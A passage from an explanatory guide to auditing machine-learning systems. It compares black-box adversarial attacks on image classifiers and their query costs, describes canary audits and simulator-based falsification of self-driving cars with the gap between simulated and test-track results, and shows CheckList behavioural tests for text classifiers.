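A tester can also do the whole search on a surrogate model. The procedure is short:

1. Obtain or train a surrogate that does the same task as the target.
2. Run a gradient search on the surrogate.
3. Send the finished image to the target and see whether it is fooled too.

The target receives one query per image. The weakness is that an image that fools the surrogate may not fool the target. Wang and colleagues used ResNet-50 to make altered photographs, then tested them on seven other networks. A ten-step attack fooled ResNet-50 on 99.6% of photographs, but fooled the other networks on between 7.5% and 36.5%.

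The single large step was much weaker than the ten small ones on ResNet-50, but it fooled each of the other seven networks more often. A long search seems to exploit peculiarities of the surrogate that other networks don't share. Several newer methods greatly reduce this problem by averaging gradients over nearby images or earlier steps. One of them, GRA, still fooled ResNet-50 on 97.5% of photographs, and it fooled the other seven on between 46.3% and 84.6%. Wang and colleagues count every altered photograph that a network misclassifies, so these figures may include a few that it would have misclassified anyway.

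The 7.5% was for ViT, which is a transformer, unlike ResNet-50. GRA's result for the same network was 46.3%. An auditor who tried only the basic attack could have mistaken a poor match between surrogate and target for robustness. *Tuning for Two Adversaries* (2025) also identifies similarity between the two models as the condition for success.

If no suitable surrogate exists, the tester can train one on the target's outputs. In *Explore the vulnerability of black-box models via diffusion models* (2025), the whole attack took 150,000 queries and about 45 minutes on one graphics processor. Because the surrogate can be reused for every image, a test of 1,000 images works out to 150 queries each, far fewer than HopSkipJump needs.

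### What the queries cost

Published results allow a rough comparison, because Wang, Andriushchenko, Chen and their colleagues all attacked ResNet-50 and worked with photographs from ImageNet or a compatible collection. The budgets are similar too:

| Method | Access to the target | Largest change | Cost per photograph | Photographs fooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten gradient steps (Wang and colleagues) | Weights | 16/255 | 10 gradient calculations | 99.6% |
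| Square Attack (Andriushchenko and colleagues) | Scores | 13/255 | Median 11 queries, mean 73 | 100% |
| HopSkipJump (Chen and colleagues) | Labels | 15/255 | 1,000 queries | 50% |
| Basic transfer from ResNet-50 to other networks (Wang and colleagues) | None before the final try | 16/255 | 1 query | 7.5% to 36.5% |

Fooling a model on a typical photograph takes about 11 queries when the attacker can see its scores and about 1,000 when the attacker sees only labels. The exact ratio is not very informative, because Chen and colleagues used only 100 photographs and their method keeps shrinking the change instead of stopping at the first success. *RLGPA* (2026) also objects to using score-based methods as a baseline for label-based ones, since a score contains more information than a label.

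Papers also differ in how they average query counts. Andriushchenko and colleagues average over successful attacks only, whereas *STROKE* (2026), which presents a newer black-box attack, includes failures and counts each as if it had used the full query limit. Suppose an attack succeeds on 90 of 100 images, using 100 queries on average, and fails on the other 10 after reaching a limit of 10,000 queries each. The first method gives an average of 100 and the second gives 1,090. The two methods give the same average for Square Attack on ResNet-50 because there were no failures.

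*Latent Danger Zone* (2025) reports forcing a chosen wrong label on one network in 93.71% of cases, with an average of 2.12 queries. Hybrid methods like this one learn from other models before querying the target. Andriushchenko and colleagues point out that query counts omit the computation needed to train substitute models, which is considerable for large photographs.

**Rate limits** can make attacks that need more queries take days longer. When Chen and colleagues wrote, Google's image-recognition service accepted 1,800 requests a minute. At that speed, testing 1,000 photographs would take about 41 minutes with Square Attack, at 73 queries each, and nearly eight days with HopSkipJump, at 20,000 queries each. At an invented price of a tenth of a cent per request, the bills would be $73 and $20,000. A service may also block a user who sends thousands of nearly identical images. A developer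 can lift these limits for an auditor, but the auditor should still report how many queries each failure took, because an outside attacker would face the limits.

**Altered outputs** can mislead a search without making the classifier more accurate. *Dashed Line Defense* (Fu, Guo and Luo, 2026) examines a defence that changes the scores but never the label. Over parts of the range, the correct category's reported lead grows as its true lead shrinks, so a method like Square Attack keeps the wrong changes. The defended classifier was 61.7% accurate under an ordinary score-based search. Fu and colleagues then wrote a search that reverses its rule whenever progress stalls, keeping changes that increase the reported lead, and accuracy fell to 41.5%. The defence would not affect a search that uses only labels.

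If the scores vary randomly by about 0.05 from one query to the next, a tester can't tell whether a change that lowered the lead by 0.01 helped. Sending each image 25 times and averaging the scores reduces the noise to a fifth, but multiplies the number of queries by 25. Noise that sometimes changes the label also disrupts HopSkipJump, because one wrong label during the halving can send the search to the wrong part of the line.

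### The canary audit

All of these searches start from images that the classifier already gets right. Jung and Szyller's audit starts instead from errors, using deliberately mislabelled training images that they call canaries. Their main experiment used CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten categories, and a network they trained on adversarial examples.

First they trained a reference model on the unaltered data and used it to choose the canaries. For each training image they computed

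lead − ε × (sum of the absolute gradients of the lead)

where the lead is the correct category's score minus the runner-up's. The second term is the worst-case shift of a linear classifier, so the result estimates how far a change within the budget could reduce the lead. They took the 500 images with the lowest results, 1% of the training set, and relabelled each as its runner-up. A picture of a cat that the reference model nearly took for a dog would become a "dog". Then they trained a new model on the altered data.

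The new model gave the planted label to 337 of the 500 canaries (67.40%). For each of these, Jung and Szyller ran 20 steps of projected gradient descent towards the true label with a budget of 8/255. They succeeded on 307 (91.10%), compared with 36.82% for the attack on ordinary test images. Half the budget was enough for 206 of the 307. Two more training runs with different random seeds gave similar rates for the canaries, 88.99% and 88.45%.

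In the canary audit, an attack succeeds when it turns a wrong answer into a correct one, the reverse of an ordinary attack. The 91% figure is therefore not the model's worst-case failure rate. The model now classifies the 307 altered canaries correctly, and it got them wrong at first because someone had trained it to. Nobody using the classifier would send it these images with these planted errors. The sample is also unrepresentative, because Jung and Szyller picked the 500 images that looked easiest to move across the boundary.

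Their control experiment supports this reading. They matched each canary with an ordinary training image of the same category and a similar closeness to the boundary, and left its label unchanged. The model gave the runner-up's label to 119 of these 500 images. A small change restored the correct answer for 118 of those 119 (99.16%), a higher rate than for the canaries, and the changes were smaller on average. Errors near the boundary are easy to reverse whether or not anyone planted them. The false labels created more of these errors, 337 instead of 119.

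The percentage also depends on how firmly the model learned the false label. In another experiment, Jung and Szyller put ten copies of each canary into the training data instead of one. The share of canaries that the model learned rose from 25.0% to 60.2%, while the share of learned canaries that a small change could reverse fell from 65.60% to 35.88%. A developer could therefore lower the second figure by training the model more thoroughly on false labels, without making it more robust.

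Comparisons between training methods have the same problem. With another method, TRADES, the model learned 98.00% of the 500 canaries, and small changes reversed 64.29% of those, compared with 91.10% for the first method. The attack succeeded on about 315 canaries with TRADES and 307 with the first method, so the gap between the percentages comes almost entirely from the number of canaries learned, which is the denominator.

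The audit is more useful for showing where a model is fragile than for rating it overall. Jung and Szyller also used it to look for counterexamples to proofs of robustness, and found none. Most of the extra time goes to training. One training run on one processor took nearly an hour and a half with the first method, compared with almost four hours with TRADES. Attacking 500 canaries took under a minute.

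### Choosing a method

The choice of attack depends first on the auditor's access to the model. An auditor with the weights should use projected gradient descent, with several restarts and at least one loss based on the scores, and add Square Attack in case the gradients are misleading. An auditor who gets only scores should use Square Attack, and one who gets only labels should use HopSkipJump. Transfer attacks suit targets that allow very few queries, preferably with several surrogate models of different designs. They are also a low-effort first step for other auditors, because any image that transfers needs no further search.

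The query budget determines how many images the auditor can test properly. Suppose an auditor has a million label-only queries to test a claim about robust accuracy at 4/255. Spending 1,000 queries on each of 1,000 photographs would be too few per photograph, because HopSkipJump's median change on ResNet-50 was still about 15/255 after 1,000 queries and slightly above 4/255 after 5,000. At 20,000 queries each, the search is strong enough to be informative but covers only 50 photographs, which leaves a sampling margin of error of up to 14 percentage points either way. A client that needs a more precise figure has to provide more queries or better access.

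The choice of search depends on the claim being tested. For a claim about a failure rate at a fixed budget, the auditor should run the same search on every image in the random sample and count the failures. If a single counterexample would refute the claim, such as the claim that no sticker can make the classifier read a stop sign as a speed limit, it makes sense to concentrate on the stop signs with the smallest lead and keep searching. For a claim about how large a change the classifier can withstand, the auditor should search for the smallest change that causes a misclassification. If the claim is about what an outsider could do, the auditor can use the weights to find weak spots quickly, but should then reproduce the failures with the outsider's access and number of queries. Canaries suit a claim about a training method, if the auditor can retrain the model and reports the canary results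 separately from the error rate on ordinary inputs.

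## Searching in a simulator and reproducing the failures outside it

The searches described so far alter a single input, such as a photograph, and check the classifier's output. In a vehicle, each output affects the next input. If a pedestrian detector misses someone for a second, the car keeps moving, and the next camera frame shows the person closer and from a different angle. To learn whether the miss ends in a collision, a tester has to run the whole system, and nobody can do that safely with real pedestrians. In a simulator, the tester can change the scene, such as when the pedestrian steps out or how far she walks before stopping.

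Engineers use the term falsification for a search, usually in a simulator, for a case that violates a stated safety requirement. The failures it finds are failures of the simulated system, and the real system may behave differently. This difference, called the reality gap, can cause false alarms, where the simulated car crashes but the real one wouldn't, and missed failures, where the real car crashes after passing in simulation.

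### Scenario, requirement, score and search

*VERIFAI* (Dreossi, Fremont and colleagues, 2019) presents a toolkit for such searches. The toolkit works with Scenic, a programming language for describing scenes. A Scenic program gives ranges instead of fixed values. For example, it might specify a car on a road with another car 4 to 10 metres ahead, outside any intersection. The computer can then generate as many such scenes as the tester wants.

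Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, used both tools to test a self-driving car, and their scenario illustrates the steps:

1. **Describe the scenario.** The car turns right at an intersection while a pedestrian crosses, stops partway and then carries on. Three values vary. The pedestrian sets off 7 to 15 seconds after the car, walks 4 to 7 metres at 1 metre per second, and hesitates for 1 to 3 seconds.
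2. **State the requirement.** The centre of the car must always stay more than 2.5 metres from the centre of the pedestrian. In metric temporal logic, a notation for conditions that unfold over time, this is **G**(dist > 2.5 m), where **G** means "at every moment".
3. **Score each run.** The score ρ is the smallest distance during the run minus 2.5 metres. A run with a closest approach of 4.05 metres scores 1.55. One with a closest approach of 1.91 metres scores −0.59 and violates the requirement.
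4. **Choose the next values.** The search looks for values that lower the score, and records every run that falls below zero.

The score has the same role as the loss in a gradient search. With only a pass or fail, the tester couldn't tell which of two safe runs came closer to an accident. Suppose starting delays of 8, 10 and 12 seconds score 3.0, 1.5 and 0.4 (invented figures). A search that follows the score would try 13 seconds next, whereas random sampling would be just as likely to go back to 8. VerifAI offers both random sampling and optimisation methods that use the results of earlier runs, and neither needs a gradient.

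A requirement can combine several conditions, such as keeping 2.5 metres away and staying below 50 km/h. The run's score is usually the lower of the two conditions' scores. But one score is in metres and the other in kilometres per hour, so the tester has to scale them, and a poor scale can leave one of the conditions with no effect on the search.

A long search may produce hundreds of failures with only a few causes. VerifAI stores the failing values in a table and can group similar ones. In *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System*, Fremont, Chiu and colleagues (2020) applied VerifAI to a neural network that steers an aircraft along a runway. They searched for conditions that made the simulated aircraft stray far from the centreline or leave the runway. They then sorted the failures into distinct types, ran further tests to confirm the cause of each,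 and retrained the network, which eliminated several of the failure types and improved overall performance.

### Adaptive stress testing and the most probable failure

A search that only minimizes the score can use any values the ranges allow, however unlikely the combination. It may find a crash in which the pedestrian sprints, stops suddenly and reverses just as the car's sensors receive their worst possible noise. The client can fairly reply that this will never happen. Adaptive stress testing avoids this problem by searching for the most probable sequence of events that ends in a failure.

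In the formulation of *Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018), a learning program acts as an adversary that disturbs the car's surroundings. *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (2020) describes the loop:

1. The program chooses the disturbances for the next moment, such as a change in the pedestrian's speed.
2. The simulator applies them and lets the system under test react.
3. The simulator returns the probability of those disturbances and reports whether a failure has occurred.
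4. The program receives a reward, which is higher for failures and for probable disturbances, and uses it to choose better next time.

*Efficient Autonomy Validation in Simulation with Adaptive Stress Testing* (2019) states the problem formally:

maximise P(s₀, a₀, …, s_t, a_t) subject to s_t ∈ E

The s's are the successive states of the simulation, the a's are the disturbances, P is the probability of the whole sequence, and E is the set of states that count as failures. The tester decides what belongs in E, which can include near misses as well as collisions, as *Finding Failures in High-Fidelity Simulation using Adaptive Stress Testing* (2021) points out. The learning program needs no information about the simulator's internal workings.

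A search for any failure might report either of two crashes, even if one is far more likely than the other. Suppose each disturbance follows a bell curve, so that a disturbance of z standard deviations is e^(−z²/2) times as likely as none. Two crashes each take five moments. The first needs a single disturbance of 5 standard deviations, which gives a factor of e^(−12.5). The second needs a disturbance of only 1 standard deviation at each moment, which gives e^(−2.5), so it is e¹⁰, or about 22,000, times as likely as the first.

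An auditor can use these probabilities to decide which failures to investigate first, and can show the client the assumptions behind the ranking. But the ranking will be wrong if the assumed probabilities are wrong. If the tester assumes that pedestrians hardly ever stop in the road, a crash involving a pedestrian who stops will rank low even if real pedestrians stop often. The probability of one sequence can also understate the system's failure rate, because thousands of less likely sequences may end in a crash too.

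Some simulated crashes would be unavoidable for any driver. Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz (2026), in *Fail2Drive*, checked for this when they built 17 new kinds of scenario in CARLA, a widely used open-source driving simulator. They wrote a rule-based driver that receives the exact position of every object, and it succeeded on 95.3% of the new routes, so almost all of them were solvable. They also paired each new route with one that had the same location and traffic but familiar objects. Across seven learned driving models, the success rate fell by an average of 22.8% relative to the familiar routes, and the researchers could attribute the drop to the new feature because nothing else differed within each pair. The four strongest models all scored zero when a wall blocked the road, usually with a life-size picture of a road printed on it. The researchers do not claim that the results carry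 over directly to real roads.

### From 1,294 simulated runs to a test track

Fremont, Kim and their co-authors ran their hesitating-pedestrian scenario in a simulator and on a track. They scanned part of GoMentum Station, a test site in Concord, California, and built a virtual copy of it in a simulator made by LG Electronics. Apollo 3.5, an open-source driving program from the Chinese company Baidu, drove the simulated car and the real one. The real car was a 2018 Lincoln with cameras and a lidar, a sensor that measures distances with laser pulses.

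They had VerifAI draw 1,294 combinations of the three values at random. About 2% of the runs violated the 2.5-metre requirement. Because the draws were random, this is a fair estimate of how much of the chosen range is unsafe in the simulator. It doesn't show how often the car would endanger a pedestrian, which also depends on how often people cross and hesitate in these ways.

Fremont and colleagues then chose seven cases to test on the track. Two had failed in simulation (F1 and F2), three had passed but lay close to failing cases (M1 to M3), and two had passed with only safe cases around them (S1 and S2). The team left out another group of failures, with long starting delays, because it was harder to reproduce with the track equipment.

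A motorised platform pulled a pedestrian dummy across the road. The platform couldn't start automatically when the car reached a given point, so someone started it by hand at the end of a countdown. Eight people needed half a day to set up the test and another half day for around 25 runs. These are the results of the 23 runs that Fremont and colleagues report:

| Case | Closest approach in simulation | Closest approach on the track, lowest and highest | Unsafe track runs |
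|---|---|---|---|
| F1 | 2.23 m | 2.06 m, 6.19 m | 2 of 4 |
| F2 | 1.91 m | 1.58 m, 3.24 m | 3 of 4 |
| M1 | 4.05 m | 7.20 m, 7.89 m | 0 of 2 |
| M2 | 4.78 m | 3.40 m, 14.38 m | 0 of 5 |
| M3 | 5.85 m | 1.94 m, 6.36 m | 1 of 3 |
| S1 | 5.45 m | 2.79 m, 8.50 m | 0 of 3 |
| S2 | 5.95 m | 6.36 m, 9.00 m | 0 of 2 |

Of the 8 runs of the failing cases, 5 were unsafe (62.5%), and in one of them the car hit the dummy. Of the 15 runs of the other cases, 14 were safe (93.3%).

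The 62.5% is very uncertain because it comes from only eight runs. Its 95% confidence interval extends from about 24% to 91%, and even that is too narrow, because it treats the runs as independent when they were two similar cases repeated four times each. The simulator still helped in choosing what to test. If its predictions had been unrelated to the track results, there would have been less than a 1% chance of at least five of the six unsafe runs falling among those eight. If the failure rate on the track had matched the simulator's 2%, random testing would have taken about 50 runs, a full day of driving, to find each unsafe one.

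The size of the simulated margin was a poor guide to the track results. M3 had the second-largest margin of the seven cases, yet one of its track runs was a very near miss. Fremont and colleagues had classed M3 as marginal because cases with similar values had failed. Those failures were a better warning than the margin, though a single run is weak evidence for a general rule.

The 2.5-metre requirement is also rather crude because it is measured from the car's centre, which is 2.1 metres from the front bumper but only 0.95 metres from the side. A dummy that passes beside the car, 2.4 metres from its centre, violates the requirement without coming close to being hit. Fremont and colleagues watched the runs and separated such cases from collisions and near-collisions.

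They replayed the track recordings to find out what had gone wrong in each of the six unsafe runs:

- **Perception** was the likely cause of one, the collision. Apollo failed to detect the dummy for at least a second. The car braked at first, then kept inching forward while the dummy stood still.
- **Prediction** was the likely cause of another. Apollo expected the pedestrian to walk around the car and treated moving forward as safe.
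- **Planning** was the likely cause of the other four. Apollo alternated between giving way to the pedestrian and going first.

A test of the detector alone could have found only the collision. The list also makes it less certain that the track reproduced the simulated failures. The two unsafe runs of F1 had different causes, one in perception and one in planning, although the pedestrian was programmed to move the same way in both. Fremont and colleagues diagnosed the track runs but not the simulated ones, so a case may have failed in simulation and on the track for different reasons. A developer who fixed only the cause found in simulation might then leave the cause of the failure on the track unfixed.

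Repeating a case also matters. F1 was unsafe in two of its four track runs, so an auditor who ran it only once would have had an even chance of dismissing it as a false alarm.

### Where the reality gap comes from

To measure how closely the simulator matched the track, Fremont and colleagues took four track runs, worked out when the dummy had actually moved, and simulated each run five times with those timings. Averaged over a whole run, the simulated and real paths differed by about 0.9 to 1.4 on a scale that combines metres and seconds, whereas repeated simulations of the same run differed from one another by 0.2 to 0.4. At the worst moments, the difference between the simulated and real paths reached 5 to 11. The simulated car turned more sharply than the real one, possibly because the simulator didn't correctly model a slight slope. Fremont and colleagues conclude that the simulator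 is not yet accurate enough to support guarantees about the real car.

The simulator is deterministic, so the differences between repeated simulations must have come from Apollo or from its connection to the simulator. Fremont and colleagues suggest repeating each simulated case before choosing track tests. Cases with consistent results are more likely to reproduce on the track, while widely varying results may mean that the driving software is too sensitive to small differences.

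*Physical AI* (2026) classifies reality gaps by what the simulator gets wrong. The simulator may model the vehicle's motion badly, or generate unrealistic sensor data, which typically causes failures under particular lighting or with particular materials. Its scenes may omit objects and layouts that occur in reality. The rule for judging success may also be wrong. For example, a rule might count a robot's insertion of a part as successful because the part reached the right depth, although it would fall out of a real fixture. Each error needs a different remedy, and any of them can grow during a run because a small mistake changes everything that follows.

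Comparing simulation and reality at matched conditions can show which measurements to trust. *Training-Independent Validation of a Learning-Based Controller for Stunt Maneuvers* (2026) makes this comparison for a controller that performs stunts such as the J-turn, in which a reversing car spins round to face forwards. A failed J-turn can roll a real vehicle, so the researchers used the simulator to find the safest conditions for a real trial. The real vehicle peaked at 5.6 metres per second and the simulated one at 12.8. On a path of the same curvature, rate of turn is proportional to speed, so the simulated vehicle should turn about 2.3 times as fast. Measurements of the path's shape carried over to reality directly, and rates did so once the researchers divided them by speed.

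The comparison also exposed a defect in the simulator. Its errors in sideways acceleration and body roll were inconsistent with each other, because a real vehicle rolls more when it accelerates more sideways. The researchers could not have found this defect from the simulated or the real data alone. But they chose the conditions where failure was least likely, so their trial is better evidence about whether measurements transfer to a real vehicle than about whether failures do.

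### One small car, four kinds of test

Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco (2025), in *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*, set out to find which part of a simulator causes wrong verdicts. They used a small-scale car on indoor tracks and tested it in four ways:

- **Simulation**, with a virtual car and virtual sensor data.
- **Vehicle-in-the-loop testing**, in which the real car drives around the room but its software receives virtual sensor data.
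- **Mixed reality**, in which the real car uses its real sensors and a computer adds virtual obstacles to the data.
- **Reality**, with a real car, real sensors and real obstacles.

They tested two driving systems. One was a neural network that turns camera images directly into driving commands. They had trained it on nearly 180,000 images from laps of the first room, half of them mirrored copies. The other was a modular system that detects obstacles with a depth sensor, plans a path around them and steers along it. The easy course had obstacles on straight sections, and the hard course had one on a bend and another just after it. A third course was in a different room. A run failed if the car hit an obstacle or left the lane.

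| System and course | Simulation | Vehicle-in-the-loop | Mixed reality | Reality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera network, easy | 0 of 5 failed | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Modular system, easy | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Camera network, hard | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Modular system, hard | 0 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 4 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| Camera network, new room | 0 of 3 | not tested | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
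| Modular system, new room | 0 of 3 | not tested | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |

All five failures in simulation were false alarms, and the simulator missed all seven real failures. Mixed-reality testing produced the same number of failures as real-world testing in every row. The car also hit the obstacle in the same place in both when the modular system collided on the hard course.

Comparing the four kinds of test shows that the false alarms came from the images, not from the simulated steering or braking. On the hard course, the camera network failed every run with virtual images, whether the car was virtual or real. With the real car and mostly real images, it never failed. The network had learned from real photographs, and the simulator's images looked quite different. On a similarity scale where 1 means identical, the simulator's images of obstacles scored 0.21 against real ones, while the mixed-reality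 images scored 0.93.

For the modular system, Lambertenghi and colleagues could test the cause directly by bypassing the obstacle detector and giving the planner the obstacles' true positions. The real car and the simulated one then each completed all eight runs of the hard course. The real failures had therefore come from detection, because obstacles appeared late in the sensor's view. The simulation had missed these failures because its data was unrealistically clean. The difference between the simulated and real paths also shrank, from 1.37 metres to 0.25.

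The simulator also modelled the car's motion badly. At the same throttle settings, the virtual car travelled 30% farther than the real one, and the radius of its left turns was 45% too small. Putting the real car in the loop removed most of these errors, but the camera network still failed every run on the hard course. The modular system failed two of eight runs, at different places from the real failures. An auditor who can afford to fix only one part of such a simulator should fix the sensor data.

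The camera network showed the opposite error in the new room, where the real car failed all three runs against an unfamiliar background and the simulated car passed all three. Lambertenghi and colleagues suspect that the simulation didn't reflect the difference between the rooms because its visuals stayed the same. The modular system, which doesn't use the camera, passed every run in the new room.

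These are small numbers from a toy-sized car on simple tracks, with a simulator that is not fully photorealistic. Lambertenghi and colleagues expect similar problems with full-sized cars and commercial simulators, though not necessarily of the same size. They also repeated the real runs until at least four succeeded, so the figure of 4 in 8 depends partly on when they stopped. Mixed reality also had an advantage because only the obstacles were virtual. It still requires a physical car, a track and cameras to follow the car's position, so it can't replace thousands of simulated runs. It suits the handful of cases that an auditor wants to check before trying them with real obstacles.

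These results look much worse for simulation than those of Fremont and colleagues, who reproduced five of eight failures. The type of failure may explain part of the difference. Four of the six unsafe runs on the California track came from planning, which depends mainly on where things are and when they move. A simulator can represent that fairly well. The wrong verdicts for the small car came mainly from what its sensors picked up. Two experiments with different cars, software and simulators can't settle this, but they suggest that an auditor should be more suspicious of a simulated failure that depends on how an object looks.

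### Finding the same scene in recorded data

Track tests are slow, and many developers already have large collections of real driving data. *Querying Labelled Data with Scenario Programs for Sim-to-Real Validation* (Kim, Shenoy and colleagues, 2021) proposes searching those collections for scenes that match a simulated failure. If a detector misses pedestrians at intersections in the simulator, the tester finds real images of pedestrians at intersections and checks whether the detector misses them too.

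The tester writes the failing scenario as a Scenic program. Each real image needs a map of the area and labels that give the position, direction and type of every object. An image matches if the program could have generated a scene with those labels, ignoring any extra objects. For the program with one car 4 to 10 metres ahead of another, the algorithm checks whether the recording car is on a road, then whether it faces the right way, and then whether some other car is within the required range. It stops at the first condition that fails and tries a different pairing of objects.

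Kim and colleagues tested the search on 700 images from nuScenes, a public collection of driving data, and compared its results with those of three people who searched for the same five scenarios by hand. The algorithm found all 49 matches on which the three people agreed, plus 20 others. Twelve of the 20 were correct matches that people had missed. The other eight were wrong because of errors in the labels, such as one that placed a pedestrian in the intersection when she was on the pavement. The algorithm saved labour but not time, since it took between 7 and 40 minutes for each scenario and the people took about an hour for all five.

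This experiment shows that the search finds matching images, but Kim and colleagues did not measure how many simulated failures persist on real data. The method also covers only single moments, which is enough to test a detector but not to show whether the car would have stopped. The collection contained no match for one scenario, in which a car cuts in from the right, and rare situations are often the ones a tester most wants to check.

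A matching real image can also lack the feature that caused the failure. The labels in this test covered position, direction and type, but not glare or the colour of a coat. If the detector failed in the simulator because of low sun, it may do well on matching images taken at noon, and the tester could wrongly dismiss the failure as a false alarm. A failure that persists on several real images is more informative, because the simulator can't have caused it.

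### What practitioners report

Song, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *In the Driver's Seat*, interviewed nine people who develop or test automated driving systems at nine companies in six countries. The interviewees' accounts fit the experiments fairly well. They judged a simulator by its purpose, and said that one good enough for testing planning or control might be unsuitable for testing perception. They found perception especially hard to test because shadows, reflections and real sensor behaviour are costly or difficult to reproduce.

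An engineering manager in Belgium said search methods and AI tools can generate critical scenarios that are unrealistic or unrepresentative of actual driving. A chief engineer in China said it is hard to judge whether generated images and lidar data are realistic. The companies keep adding scenarios from road recordings, but none of the nine people described an established way to decide when a collection is realistic or complete enough.

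According to the interviews, developers often shrink or convert a neural network to run on a car's computer, and the converted version may behave differently from the one they tested. A better simulator wouldn't remove this difference, so an auditor needs to know which version ran in the simulator.

Failures on real vehicles can be hard to reproduce too. A system tester in China described critical failures that occur only occasionally, even under seemingly identical conditions, and take several teams and suppliers to investigate. Song and colleagues' interviewees knew of no effective general solution. Incomplete vehicle logs make the work harder, and some countries restrict the transfer of such data abroad.

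Seven of the nine interviewees were existing contacts of the researchers or their industry partners, so the sample may not represent the industry. The interviews show which problems practitioners run into, but not how often.

### How often simulated failures transfer

No one has yet established a general figure for the share of simulated failures that also occur in reality. In *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing*, Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues (2026) reviewed 235 studies that measure the gap between simulation and reality or try to reduce it, and say only that failures "may transfer only partially". Of these studies, 76% propose ways to reduce the gap. Only 34 studies report safety outcomes such as collisions, and 8 of those report pass/fail results or how often the automated system had to hand over control.

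Far more of the studies (107) compare sensor data or the output of perception software. These comparisons alone can't show whether a test verdict would change. More realistic images may not change the car's behaviour, and a small timing error can turn a pass into a fail when the car is braking at the last moment. The survey also warns against treating agreement between several simulators as proof, because they may share the same errors.

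Its authors ask researchers to run the same cases in simulation and in reality and to publish all four combinations of pass and fail. The two experiments with real cars can be arranged in this way by sorting each real run according to the simulator's verdict on the same set-up:

| Simulation | Reality | Fremont and colleagues | Lambertenghi and colleagues, small car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failed | Failed | 5 | 0 |
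| Failed | Passed (false alarm) | 3 | 5 |
| Passed | Failed (missed failure) | 1 | 7 |
| Passed | Passed | 14 | 17 |

Set-ups that had passed in simulation failed 1 in 15 real runs on the California track and 7 in 24 with the small car. Combining the two columns would make little sense, because the researchers chose their cases in different ways and neither set represents ordinary driving.

An auditor who tests only the simulated failures on the track can fill in just the first two rows. The auditor learns how many of those failures were false alarms, but nothing about the failures the simulator missed. Fremont and colleagues used 15 of their 23 track runs to test cases that had passed in simulation, and one of those 15 was among the six unsafe runs they found.

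## Writing tests from knowledge of the task

Someone who knows the task can start from a guess about where a classifier will fail, whereas a gradient search finds inputs that raise the loss and a simulator varies only what its designers made variable. For example, a forum moderator knows that people quote insults to object to them, and can check within a minute whether a toxicity classifier flags the objection. An audit needs a set of such tests that covers the task and that other people can repeat.

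### CheckList and its three types of test

*Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) describes CheckList, a procedure for testing language-processing programs. The tester first lists the abilities the task requires. CheckList provides ten to start with, including vocabulary, negation, the order of events and robustness to typing errors. For each ability, the tester writes templates with blanks, such as "I {NEGATION} {POSITIVE VERB} the {THING}". Five negations, six verbs and ten things would produce 300 sentences. The tester can use a language model to generate more words for a blank, then keep the ones that fit.

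The tester also states the expected result, in one of three ways:

- **Minimum functionality tests** use simple inputs with a known label. A sentiment classifier shouldn't call "The food is not poor" negative.
- **Invariance tests** make a change that shouldn't matter, such as replacing one city with another in a complaint about an airline. The classifier fails if its label changes and its probability moves by more than 0.1.
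- **Directional expectation tests** make a change whose effect has a known direction. If the tester adds "You are lame" to a message, the sentiment score shouldn't become more positive by more than 0.1.

The second and third types come from metamorphic testing, a software-engineering method that checks how two outputs relate. The tester doesn't need to know the correct label of either input, so these tests can use thousands of unlabelled real messages. But a classifier that gives every input the same score would pass all of them, so they can't replace tests with known labels.

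### A small test for a toxicity classifier

Suppose a classifier scores comments from 0 to 1 and flags those above 0.5. An auditor chooses ten groups of people, such as immigrants and women, and five insulting adjectives, such as "disgusting", which make 50 combinations. The auditor also takes 200 unlabelled comments from the site. All the results here are invented:

| Test | Type | Input | Passes if | Passed |
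|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain insult | Minimum functionality | "{GROUP} are {INSULT}." | Flagged | 48 of 50 (96%) |
| Objection to an insult | Minimum functionality | "Nobody should call {GROUP} {INSULT}." | Not flagged | 9 of 50 (18%) |
| Named group | Invariance | Five neutral sentences, with "people" changed to each group | Label stays the same, or score moves by at most 0.1 | 38 of 50 (76%) |
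| Typing error | Invariance | 200 real comments, with two letters swapped | Label stays the same, or score moves by at most 0.1 | 182 of 200 (91%) |
| Added insult | Directional expectation | The same 200 comments, with "You are an idiot" added | Score falls by at most 0.1 | 196 of 200 (98%) |

The insults and the objections use the same 50 combinations, so the auditor can also count the pairs in which the classifier gets both sentences right. Suppose it does so for 8 pairs (16%). A classifier that flagged everything would pass 50 of the 100 cases, close to the 57 this one passes, but would get no pairs right. The pair count is therefore a better measure of whether the classifier can tell an insult from an objection.

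The classifier may be reacting to the insulting word and ignoring the rest of the sentence. To check, the auditor can replace the insult with a harmless adjective, as in "Nobody should call immigrants tall". If the classifier stops flagging the sentence, the insulting word probably caused the error.

All 50 cases share one sentence pattern, and people object to insults in many other ways, so the 18% is not an estimate of how often the classifier accepts real objections. The auditor would probably learn more from adding five patterns than from adding 50 groups.

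### What CheckList found in commercial products

Ribeiro and colleagues tested sentiment classifiers sold by Microsoft, Google and Amazon. Microsoft's and Amazon's classifiers failed on every test sentence like "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't", and Google's failed on 90.4% of them. Adding a negative phrase to a tweet made Google's score noticeably more positive in 34.6% of cases. A research model called BERT was 91.5% accurate on ordinary test sentences that contained a negation, but it failed 84.8% of the test cases with the negation at the end. The ordinary sentences presumably contained other clues to the right answer.

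Microsoft's own team then spent about five hours with the method. Their product had been through many rounds of testing and customer complaints, but they still found many bugs they hadn't known about. They also thought of tests that Ribeiro and colleagues had missed, including some with hashtags like "#IHateYou".

In a separate experiment, 18 people with experience of language software had two hours to test a model that detects duplicate questions. Six worked unaided, six received the list of abilities, and six received the list and the template tools:

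| Average per person | Unaided | List of abilities | List and templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abilities tested | 3.2 | 7.5 | 7.8 |
| Cases per test | 7.3 | 5.0 | 198 |
| Bugs worth fixing | 2.2 | 5.5 | 6.2 |

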